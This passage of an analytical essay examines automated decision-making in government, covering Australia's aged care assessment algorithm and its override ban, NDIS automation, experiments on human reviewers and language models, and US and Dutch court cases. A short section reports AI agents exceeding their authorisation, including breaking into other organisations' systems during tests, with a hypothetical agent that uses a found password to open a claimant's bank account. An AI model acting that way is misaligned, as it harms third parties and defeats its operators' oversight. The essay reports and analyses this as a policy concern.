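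Rae's best argument for the new system is speed. He says the median wait for an assessment is now under a month, whereas some people used to wait ten months. The audit office gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but the improvement may well be real. But it doesn't justify the ban on overrides, because the department changed the questionnaire, the assessment organisations and their contracts at around the same time. Recording a disagreement would also take little extra time for an assessor who has already spent three hours with someone.

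### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a result can ask the department for an internal review. At the Senate hearing, Pugh reported around 800 requests since November. The department had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24. iTnews later reported 834 requests, and Liao gives 989, of which the department had finalised 606 by early June.

| Outcome of finalised requests, early June 2026 | Number |
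|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department varied it or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| No outcome reported | 65 |
| **Total finalised** | **606** |

People made 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the old system. The new total is equivalent to about 1,700 a year, ten times as many. More assessments account for some of the increase, but hardly all of it.

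The department decided 224 review requests on their merits and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59%. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and those who persist to the end may have the strongest cases. The department may also have changed some results because an assessor entered a wrong answer, not because the scoring was at fault.

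Rae makes the opposite error by assuming that everyone who did not complain got the right result. He told ABC Radio Perth that only about 0.5% of people ask for a review, and inferred that the tool gets the result right more than 99% of the time. Many applicants are ill or have dementia, and according to the Hindustan Times article, they often don't know how the scoring led to their level. The 132 changed decisions amount to about 0.05% of the 260,000 assessments that Rae said the system had completed in two quarters. The true error rate could be far higher, and the department could estimate it only by having independent clinicians reassess a random sample.

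Individual reports have the same limitation. According to iTnews, many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support. This could mean either that the old assessors had given them too much or that the new algorithm gave them too little. Ageing Australia, the industry's main association, sent the government more than 150 examples of wrong results. Its members earn more when their clients have more funding, but they also see daily whether the care is enough.

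The review figures give mixed support to the step about recourse. People can challenge a result, hundreds have done so, and many have succeeded. But an assessor who thought a level was wrong could once set a different one. Now the older person or her family has to notice the problem, ask for a review and wait, often while managing with too little help. Of the people whose requests the department finalised, more than a third had withdrawn them. Some may have obtained a new assessment instead, while others may have given up or died.

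### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating the system in April 2026. At first he examined complaints about it, not the algorithm itself. Critics found this distinction close to absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). But in his report of 26 October, he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and he made ten recommendations.

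According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not learn how an assessor's answers produced a result. Rule-based systems need not be opaque, and this one was opaque only because the department had not published the rules. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, 11 months after launch and 20 days before the report. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

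He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. One was to provide a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions, which would be more a job for the whole government than for one department.

The department and Anderson also disagreed about testing. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This is consistent with Liao's report that Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators question officials about spending, revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout.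 Trials can show that assessors understand the questions without showing that the scores lead to the right amount of care.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that he called many outcomes inappropriate, but he based this on the cases he examined, not on a measured rate. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case is a good reason to doubt the priority rules, but it can't support the claim in The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm is "consistently underassessing" people's needs.

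His conclusions about the law and administration are firmer. He concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of the legal rules it had itself created, and that it might still misunderstand them. It had also failed to check that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports. This finding weakens both sides' arguments, because supporters of an override want to trust the assessor's clinical judgement and the department says the tool is only as strong as the information the assessor enters.

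Anderson recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority rules, and plans to publish the review and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027, when the algorithm will have been setting people's care for more than a year.

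### Parliament and the missing override

On 9 February 2026, three months after the launch, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in the lower house whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). On 20 February, crossbenchers, who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition, wrote to Rae that many of their constituents were struggling with the changes (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026).

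The source of the ban on overrides was harder to find. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, sits on the committee that scrutinises delegated legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. He told the Senate in March that he had found the ban on page 37 of a user guide for assessors. The guide referred to rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which did not mention overrides. When the Rules came before his committee, nobody had suggested that guidance would forbid overrides.

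Atkinson told the inquiry that the legislation prevents overrides. She and Scarr could both be right. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. The Rules could therefore remove the override by prescribing the tool and giving nobody the power to depart from it. To object in time, senators would have had to notice that the Rules lacked this power. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to check how their laws become software, and this case suggests that parliaments would also need to check who can correct the software.

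In June the government ordered a rapid review of the priority rules, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that human oversight would not be part of it. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, then introduced a bill co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock. The bill would restore assessors' discretion, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. The Senate passed it on 2 July, and only the governing Labor party voted against it.

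That morning, Rae promised a remedy of his own. Delegates would be able to refer a case to the System Governor, who is the head of the health department, and who could then use discretion. The government had already let delegates send an assessment back if they found errors in it. The resulting arrangements differ in who can act and in what they can correct:

| Route | Who can change the result | What it can correct | Position in late 2026 |
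|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the assessment | The assessor, by changing the answers | Wrong information | In use |
| Internal review | The department, if the person asks | A decision the person disputes | In use |
| Escalation | The head of the department, if a delegate refers the case | A complex case that the rules fit badly | Review route due in January 2027 |
| The Senate's bill | The assessor | Any result that understates need or priority | Not law |

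Escalation would help the woman with motor neurone disease in the earlier example if the delegate referred her case and the department acted quickly. It would also keep departures from the rule in one place, making them easier to compare. But the department that wrote the rule would decide when to depart from it, and a small central office could create a new queue.

The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews later reported on it. In November, a Senate committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including immediately changing the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to the news aggregator Head Topics. A year after launch, assessors still could not override the algorithm.

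Legislators received plenty of usable complaints in this case, although the fourth step of the argument predicts fewer. They identified the main problem within months and won concessions, including the motor neurone disease pathway and the promise of escalation. But the Senate could not force a change that the government opposed in the lower house. Senators met the same obstacle over Robodebt.

That obstacle exists with or without software, so automation is not the only cause. But automation did change what the government could achieve by refusing to make changes. A minister who wanted human assessors to apply a stricter standard would have had to persuade them, and many would have made exceptions for people in obvious need. The algorithm applies the standard to everyone from the first day. Rae regards this as fair, and it is for people whom strict assessors used to treat badly. It also means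 that nobody involved in the assessment can soften the result while Parliament debates the issue.

### Disability insurance and "evaluative determinations"

The government has proposed wider powers to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A 2026 bill would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum, quoted by iTnews, defines these as including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming "a state of mind".

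The last phrase sounds odd because software has no state of mind in the ordinary sense. Statutes often let an official do something if she is satisfied that a condition holds, and a provision like this one would let a computer's output count as her being satisfied. Suppose a man with a spinal injury asks for a second wheelchair to keep at work. An official deciding whether this is reasonable can phone him and ask how he gets to the office. A computer can decide it only if someone has already defined what counts as reasonable, or if a model has learned a pattern from earlier decisions.

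The aged care tool at least applies a fixed rule that officials could publish. The NDIS provision covers decisions that Parliament had left to judgement because it could not write a rule for them. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote that the bill should have much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, and that an automated decision would be harder to review.

In *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* (Butler, 2026), the minister said that the bill would make the scheme "safer, clearer and more sustainable", and mentioned safeguards for people who need continuous 24-hour care. By citing sustainability, Butler appealed to cost more openly than Rae did for the aged care tool, although the claim was about the whole bill and not automation alone.

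Having trained staff approve each NDIS plan could be a valuable safeguard, but the aged care system shows that approval can offer little protection. Aged care delegates approve every result but can check only the information it is based on. NDIS staff would protect participants better if they could substitute a different plan and had enough time to work out when one was needed.

The aged care algorithm offers no direct evidence for the fifth step, about misaligned AI. It applies rules that people wrote, and its faults come from those people. The NDIS provision is more relevant because, as iTnews describes it, it covers computer systems in general. Nothing in that description would prevent a later government from using a learned model to make evaluative determinations. If such a model pursued the wrong goal, the law might already treat its output as a valid exercise of judgement. There is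 no evidence that the government plans to use a learned model this way.

### A framework still without a draft

Australia has no general law on how its federal agencies may automate decisions. The government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on such a law as one of five AI safety priorities. Public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025. By 5 November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had not announced when it would release a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

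Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September. It would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision about them, explain the grounds and guarantee a right to review. The lower house was still considering it in November. That month, the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, called for compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body with power to investigate them.

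A register would fill a large gap. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, iTnews reports, and none explained clearly how. Nine others referred to automated decisions without confirming that they made any. A senator who wanted to know which other systems lack an override would have to ask each agency in turn.

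## Experiments with officials, citizens and AI models

The Australian Senate voted to let aged care assessors override the algorithm. That power would protect older people only if assessors recognised wrong results and changed them for good reasons. It is hard to tell from case histories whether reviewers do this, because disputed law, hurried staff and defensive ministers also affect the outcome. Experiments can vary one condition while holding the others constant, and researchers have run them on people who review automated advice, on members of the public who read about AI in government, and on AI models given administrative cases.

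### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

People who review a machine's advice may accept it when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), or reject it even when they know the machine is more accurate than a person (algorithm aversion). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) says that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which mistake is more likely. It cites earlier research suggesting that people may rely on a machine too much when the task is complex or time is short, and rely on it less when they have to answer to others for the result. A caseworker with a backlog of complicated claims may therefore accept too much of the machine's advice.

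Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) distinguish automation bias, a general deference to machines, from following a machine's advice when it fits a stereotype. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

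If officials behave in the same way, human review could make a fair system unfair. Suppose software wrongly refuses 50 claims from a minority group and 50 from everyone else. If reviewers correct 10 of the minority group's refusals and 25 of the others, the minority group will be left with 40 wrongful refusals and everyone else with 25.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no stereotyping either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefit affair, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

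*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines how staff used a risk score to screen real calls to a child maltreatment hotline. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some calls, and the staff followed those less often than correct ones. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score looked odd. An official who sees only a score and a summary written by the same software has less to compare the score with.

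Two recent experiments with AI assistants are less encouraging, although they did not test officials. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but made no significant difference on the others. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. People who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

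Review with these error rates would be poor protection in a benefits office. If reviewers did equally well at checking the less accurate software in the earlier cost model, which decides eight cases in 100 wrongly, they would reject about three of the eight wrong decisions, but also about 21 of the 92 correct ones. Unless they then investigated the rejected cases properly, they could introduce more errors than they removed. Ordinary claims may be easier to judge than these questions, which the researchers selected because the model was unsure of its answers.

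How software presents its work may matter as much as how carefully people check it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of showing an AI assistant's work to people checking facts. Some improved accuracy most when the assistant was right but reduced it most when the assistant was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. One method showed people the evidence the assistant had found, alongside search results, but not its conclusion. It was the only one that helped when the assistant was right without doing harm when the assistant was wrong.

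A benefits agency could copy this design by having software find the cleaner's payslips and hospital letter and pass them to an official without proposing an award. The official would then have to read the papers and decide for herself, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

Neither experiment reproduces months of routine work, and a test that lasts an hour can't measure how such work changes officials. An official who has approved 400 correct results in a row may stop looking for the next wrong one, or may learn to recognise the kinds of case that the software handles badly.

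### How the public reacts to AI in government

Most people will never see the software that decides claims and will judge it from descriptions. Wuttke and colleagues tested the effect of such descriptions in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which made it harder to select only the results that supported their theory. The participants came from an online panel and resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, but were not a random sample.

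Each participant read three descriptions of how a country might run its tax administration, its welfare benefits and its bail decisions. The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each description. One version described human officials, including their delays and mistakes. Another described an AI system and its benefits, such as the welfare system that cut decision times from weeks to days, applied the criteria consistently and reduced costs. The other three repeated those benefits and each added a problem with dependency, contestability or assessability.

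After each description, participants rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two measured trust in government and two measured a feeling of lost control, for example by asking whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected their lives.

| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
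| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state can no longer manage without it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but people can hardly challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody knows how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description made people trust the government more and feel less in control. Adding any of the three problems more than cancelled the gain in trust. The share of people who scored above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% with the dependent state. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about one of the problems wanted the government to use less AI.

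Wuttke and colleagues call the effects robust across all three fields, but the welfare results are weaker than this suggests. In the welfare case, describing the benefits raised trust by 0.67 points, more than in the other two fields. It also raised felt loss of control by 0.23 points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The drops in trust when people read about dependency (p = 0.056) or about decisions that were hard to challenge (p = 0.114) could also be due to chance. Reading about any of the three problems still clearly increased felt loss of control. Each field had only a third of the data, so its estimates were bound to be less precise.

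The wording of the descriptions may account for part of the effect. The dependency version for welfare described an agency "at the mercy of the AI system" and reported experts' warnings. No version described human officials who gave no reasons or were hard to challenge. The experiment therefore can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad administration, which people might resent just as much from human officials.

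The experiment also measured how people felt about imaginary cases, not how much control they had. Someone may feel powerless before an agency even though she could easily get its decisions corrected, or be satisfied with a fast system until it refuses her claim and she finds that no official can change the result. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about the second situation, in which services improve while control declines.

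Even so, perceptions affect whether legislators hear complaints. The favourable description resembles a government press release, and people who read it trusted the government more. They objected much more strongly when they also learned about the problems. If voters react to real systems in the same way, fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody publishing the problems, and journalists and auditors can't do that if the agency keeps the problems secret.

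### Language models and rules with exceptions

Experiments can also test whether the software decides correctly. Benefit rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. For example, a claimant might have to report her earnings within seven days unless she is in hospital, but the hospital exemption might not apply if she has authorised someone else to report for her. To decide the cleaner's case, an official or a model has to apply all three parts in the right order.

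In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 cases from four sets of rules. Leading models made no mistakes on 43 cases about the English language requirement for British immigration. They did worse on an invented spacecraft certification law that had three levels of exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right (89.7%). The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times.

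An agency that used the same model to handle complaints about those seven decisions would probably confirm them all. All the errors went against applicants who met the requirements.

A revised prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrong refusals from seven to four. But the model now wrongly approved 20 cases, and its overall accuracy fell to 64.7%. An agency that tested the new prompt only on its past refusals would have recorded an improvement.

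When the researchers repeated the test in April, the model's error rate had dropped to 1.5%, or one case, although its name and version had not changed. An agency can therefore test and approve a model, then unknowingly use one that behaves differently. The next change could raise the error rate. Caputo's proposal that agencies announce significant changes would not work unless suppliers told the agencies about them.

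Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results because their company, Aethis, sells an alternative in which a language model helps translate the law into code once, and rule-based software then applies that code to every case. This system got all 225 cases right, but this only shows that it follows its own encoded rules consistently. Robodebt also applied its formula consistently, so people still have to check that the code matches the law, as Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to do.

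A comparison on 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests by other researchers, is stronger evidence for the company's approach. The company's system was more accurate than each of three leading language models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. Its advantage was smaller on 20 deliberately difficult insurance cases. One of four language model configurations matched the system's perfect score, and the other three failed the same case.

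An agency choosing between a model and its staff would also need to know how often caseworkers misapply such rules, since a model that makes mistakes may still be more accurate than they are.

### Language models that rank people in need

When a city has too few homes for its homeless households, somebody must decide who gets help first, and no statute gives the correct answer. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real assessments from homelessness services in St. Louis to test how language models would make this choice.

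The assessments were questionnaires about matters such as health, housing history and where people slept. St. Louis had turned the answers into scores to help caseworkers decide who should come first. The researchers repeatedly gave a model two households' answers and asked which should get longer-term housing with support. They combined the model's choices into a complete ranking, then repeated the whole process on the same data.

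A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the model put everyone in the same order both times, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B, first run and second run | DeepSeek 7B, first run and second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Of the 561 young people, 103 actually received one of the more intensive services. If DeepSeek had chosen the 103, a second run would have selected only about 20 of the same people. Whether the other 83 or so got a home would have depended on which run the agency used.

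The models' rankings were also almost unrelated to the official scores, with correlations ranging from −0.20 to 0.22. A model that disagrees with the scores isn't necessarily wrong, because critics say the main scoring system is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs.

The scores and models can also be compared with caseworkers' actual decisions. In pairs of single adults where only one received intensive help, the main official score ranked that person higher about 69% of the time, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. Guessing would achieve 50%. A second official score, at 60%, did no better than Llama. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models were much better than guessing. Caseworkers could offer only the housing available that day, and no questionnaire could predict what that would be.

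The experiment does not show that the newest models would be equally erratic, because Pokharel and colleagues used small models that they had not trained for the task. They chose models that could run on their own computers to protect confidential records. The experiment also didn't measure how often two caseworkers would agree on the same households. Human decisions can vary widely, as the regional differences in Australian aged care suggest, so an erratic model is not necessarily worse than human officials.

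The researchers gave eight larger models a simpler test, in which the models chose between households in ten pairs whose descriptions were already public. They compared the models' choices with those of 458 members of the public in an earlier study. GPT-4 at first refused on the ground that it was unqualified, but answered when the researchers asked again. The models' choices were fairly stable across repeated runs on the same pair.

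In one version, the models were given only the predicted risk that each household would become homeless again. Seven of the eight then favoured the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the one with the higher risk. American homelessness services currently prioritise the most vulnerable, so most of the models would have reversed the official policy. People in the earlier study were also split between these two preferences. Either choice is defensible, but in a democracy the people who make it should be answerable to voters. If an agency used a model without specifying the priority, the supplier's training would determine it.

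### Built-in priorities and unequal treatment

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested how each of 20 language models distributed work among the members of a simulated community. Giving more work to the most productive people raised the total return but increased inequality. Most models favoured the total return even when this caused severe inequality.

A finance ministry might prefer this default, while a welfare ministry might object to it. But the models did not follow it reliably, and their choices shifted easily when the researchers limited the length of the answer or added social pressure to the wording. Officials who shortened a model's reports to save reading time could therefore unintentionally change who received help. A real agency would give its model a statute and detailed instructions, which the imaginary community lacked, and these might reduce the effect.

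A model may also treat claimants differently because of how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes a test with 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits, which compares how often a model describes people from different social groups as eligible. For example, two claimants who report the same income and rent are legally entitled to the same answer, even if one writes in formal English and the other makes the mistakes of someone who learned the language as an adult.

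A hundred questions can be enough to detect a large bias, but they can't reliably detect a small one. If a model were one percentage point less likely to approve claims from a group of a million people, 10,000 of them could lose money. An agency could look for such differences by submitting the same claims in different writing styles, and testing software this way costs far less than testing caseworkers.

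### AI agents that exceed their authority

Poor rankings and misread exceptions are failures of competence, whereas an AI agent that does something its operators have not authorised is closer to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during security tests.

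These incidents took place in testing and training, and none involved an agent deciding benefit claims or doing other administrative casework. They show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often this would happen in a benefits office, where the tasks and tools would be different. An agency might miss such a case if it checked the agent's results but not its actions.

Suppose an agency tells an agent to verify the cleaner's wages. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to open her bank account and calculates the right payment. The agent would pass a test of accuracy. To detect the breach, the agency would need a complete record of what the agent did and somebody with the time to read it. The minimal privileges that Rojas recommended for AI agents at the Agriculture Department would help by denying the agent the means to reach the account.

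### What experiments can test in the larger argument

The experiments are most relevant to recourse, the third step of the argument. They provide mixed evidence on whether human reviewers correct wrong results, and they identify errors that a claimant would struggle to detect. Agencies could get better evidence from their own offices. Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage. A benefits agency could similarly place files with known mistakes in reviewers' queues and record how many they catch under different caseloads and displays. It could also send randomly chosen claimants a fuller explanation of a refusal and check whether more wrong decisions are corrected.

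None of these experiments tested whether tight budgets lead agencies to delegate. Testing this would require comparing otherwise similar agencies with different budgets, and few finance ministries would agree to randomize budgets for research. The allocation tests show how a model might make a political choice if a government delegated it, but they don't test whether governments would do so.

Legislative control is even harder to study. Researchers could give some legislative aides the original complaints and others a summary written by the agency's software, then ask both groups to find a hidden fault. This would test whether automated summaries conceal problems, but not whether a parliament that knew of the fault could force a minister to act, which was the main obstacle in Australia.

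A simulated agency could also help test the fifth step. Researchers could train a model to pursue the wrong goal, hide it among working systems and measure how long officials took to find it with strong and weak appeals processes. This would test part of the compounding mechanism over days or weeks. But the argument concerns changes over years, as experienced caseworkers retire, the agency replaces them with software and a new government inherits the system, and no experiment has yet observed a government for that long.

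## The legal record: courts and statutes on automated decisions

Lawsuits can last long enough to cover changes that are too slow to show up in experiments. In 2012, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over cuts to care budgets that software had calculated. They won in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, reported in November 2025 on its web page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state had still not introduced a fair replacement. Such cases bear mainly on the third step of the argument, that automation weakens recourse, because the court records describe what claimants needed to challenge decisions and how agencies kept it from them.

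### What a challenge requires

Suppose software cuts the cleaner's housing benefit from $900 a month to $500. She first needs notice of the decision and of her right to object. She would learn of both from a letter about the cut, but if the software had only marked her as a possible fraudster, she might never hear about it. She also needs reasons. If the agency writes only "Your assessed income has changed," she won't know that the program averaged her wages.

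If she suspects the average is the problem, she has to see the calculation to prove it, and the agency may refuse to show it because the formula belongs to a supplier. She then needs someone with the power to replace the wrong decision. Staff typed in her wages correctly, so a hearing officer who can only check that will confirm the cut.

All of this takes time and money. She is losing $4,800 a year, which would not pay a lawyer and a statistician to examine the program, even if the same fault affects thousands of other people. Failing at any stage can end the challenge. If 70% of the people with a good case who reached each stage got through it, only about 17% would get through all five.

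### How US courts weigh the cost of a hearing

American courts apply the constitutional right to due process to decide how much of this help the state owes a claimant. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), residents of New York City challenged the way officials stopped their welfare payments. The Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped paying, since people might have nothing to live on while they waited. Claimants could speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could find one. An impartial official had to decide the case and give reasons.

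Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court required less. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire, and he argued that it should have held a hearing first. The US Supreme Court told judges to consider three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far another safeguard would reduce it;
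- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work the safeguard would require.

The court decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. According to the Social Security Administration's summary, the court found that the burdens of earlier hearings would outweigh their advantages. A dissenting judge pointed out that the Eldridge family had meanwhile lost their home.

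*Mathews* allows a government short of money to argue that it can't afford a safeguard, but it also requires judges to count the citizen's loss, which the agency in the earlier cost model ignored. Suppose an official telephones each person before the software's decision takes effect, at $30 a case, and this halves the software's error rate from 8% to 4%. With the earlier figures, the agency saves only $1 per case in appeals, so it would not make the calls. Citizens avoid losses of $80 per case, so a judge who counted both the agency's savings and the citizens' should require the calls. Judges rarely have these figures and don't calculate this precisely, but the test lets claimants bring their losses into the comparison.

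### Idaho's budget tool

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho applied the test to software that limited spending on home and community care for about 3,600 adults under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form. The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before making further adjustments.

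The state had built the tool from poor data. It began with 3,512 records but could use only 733, about a fifth, because the others had errors or gaps. One of the discarded records gave a person's budget as $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool would set too low a budget for 10% to 15% of people. The state argued that the average person spent less than their budget allowed, but the judge replied that this did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small.

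People whose budgets fell faced obstacles in challenging the decision. The notices did not explain why a budget had fallen. A manager could raise it only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and the manager did not give reasons for refusing. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not change the budget themselves. The state also barred claimants from using the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings because a publisher held the copyright, although a difference of a few points in the score could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

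Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked a programme manager how the state made sure that people without a family, guardian or willing helper could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Idaho once let officials reconsider the tool's figures, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. The state then abolished this step. The increases suggest that officials who could override the tool often found reasons to, although, as with the Australian aged care reviews, the percentage is not the tool's error rate.

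The court held that the unreliable tool and the weak appeals system both violated due process. It ordered the state to plan improvements with the claimants' lawyers, test the tool regularly, define "health and safety" in writing and make sure everyone who appealed had a competent helper. Writing clear standards would cost money, but the judge thought quicker hearings would recover some of it.

Before 2016, an injunction had already restored the first claimants' budgets to their level before July 2011, and the court later extended it to everyone in the programme. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the injunction in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). Replacing the tool has taken much longer. The settlement promised people copies of their scoring records, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, but the state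 later considered another tool whose publisher did not allow claimants to see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), a judge found that withholding the manual, even during appeals, "defies logic". In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps it carry out its orders, to speed up the work.

### Arkansas and the formula that came back

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people could have. The state argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the new assessment was "much more objective", according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the claimants, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts. By November, a federal judge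 had ruled that the state had not given them adequate notice of how it now set their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016).

One claimant, Bradley Ledgerwood, won an appeal, but the hearing officer restored only his own hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that he then joined six others in a lawsuit against the system, arguing that the state had adopted it without properly telling the public. They said the system had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The state's supreme court let a temporary ban on the cuts stand and held that claimants could sue without first finishing the agency's own appeals, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

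In May 2018, the trial judge banned the algorithm until the state adopted it through the proper procedure. The department responded with an emergency rule that used the same formula, and a panel of legislators approved it. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court. The department then invited public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, so the judge lifted the ban in October. In April 2019, the supreme court overturned the contempt order by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports.

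The claimants won on procedural grounds, so the state did not have to show that the formula gave people enough care. This fits Caputo's account of American administrative law, in which courts increasingly check an agency's procedure instead of judging the substance of its decision. A public consultation can improve a formula only if the agency has to respond to what it learns.

The ban also harmed people who were waiting for help. By the time it ended, the department had a backlog of almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the claimants' lawyers thought nurses could have taken over again, but a federal official told the state it could not return to nurses' discretion. A judge is likely to hesitate to stop a system if the agency has no other lawful way to decide claims.

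Arkansas began using a different method in 2019. According to the claimants' lawyer, it found 30% of people in the programme ineligible, and the state cut many of them off before they could appeal. The claimants sued again and obtained a settlement of almost $500,000 and better appeals, but only because they found a way to sue individual officials. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* explains that people who sue a state over Medicaid normally can't recover the benefits they lost, even if they win. In the earlier cost model, a ruling that covered everyone could make bad software expensive. Such a ruling is a much weaker deterrent if the state only has to stop using the software and can keep the money it saved.

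### Secret models and credit scores in Europe

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from different public bodies and identify people who might be committing tax or benefit fraud. Several organisations challenged the law behind it. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court also ordered the government to stop using SyRI (Human Rights Watch, 2020).

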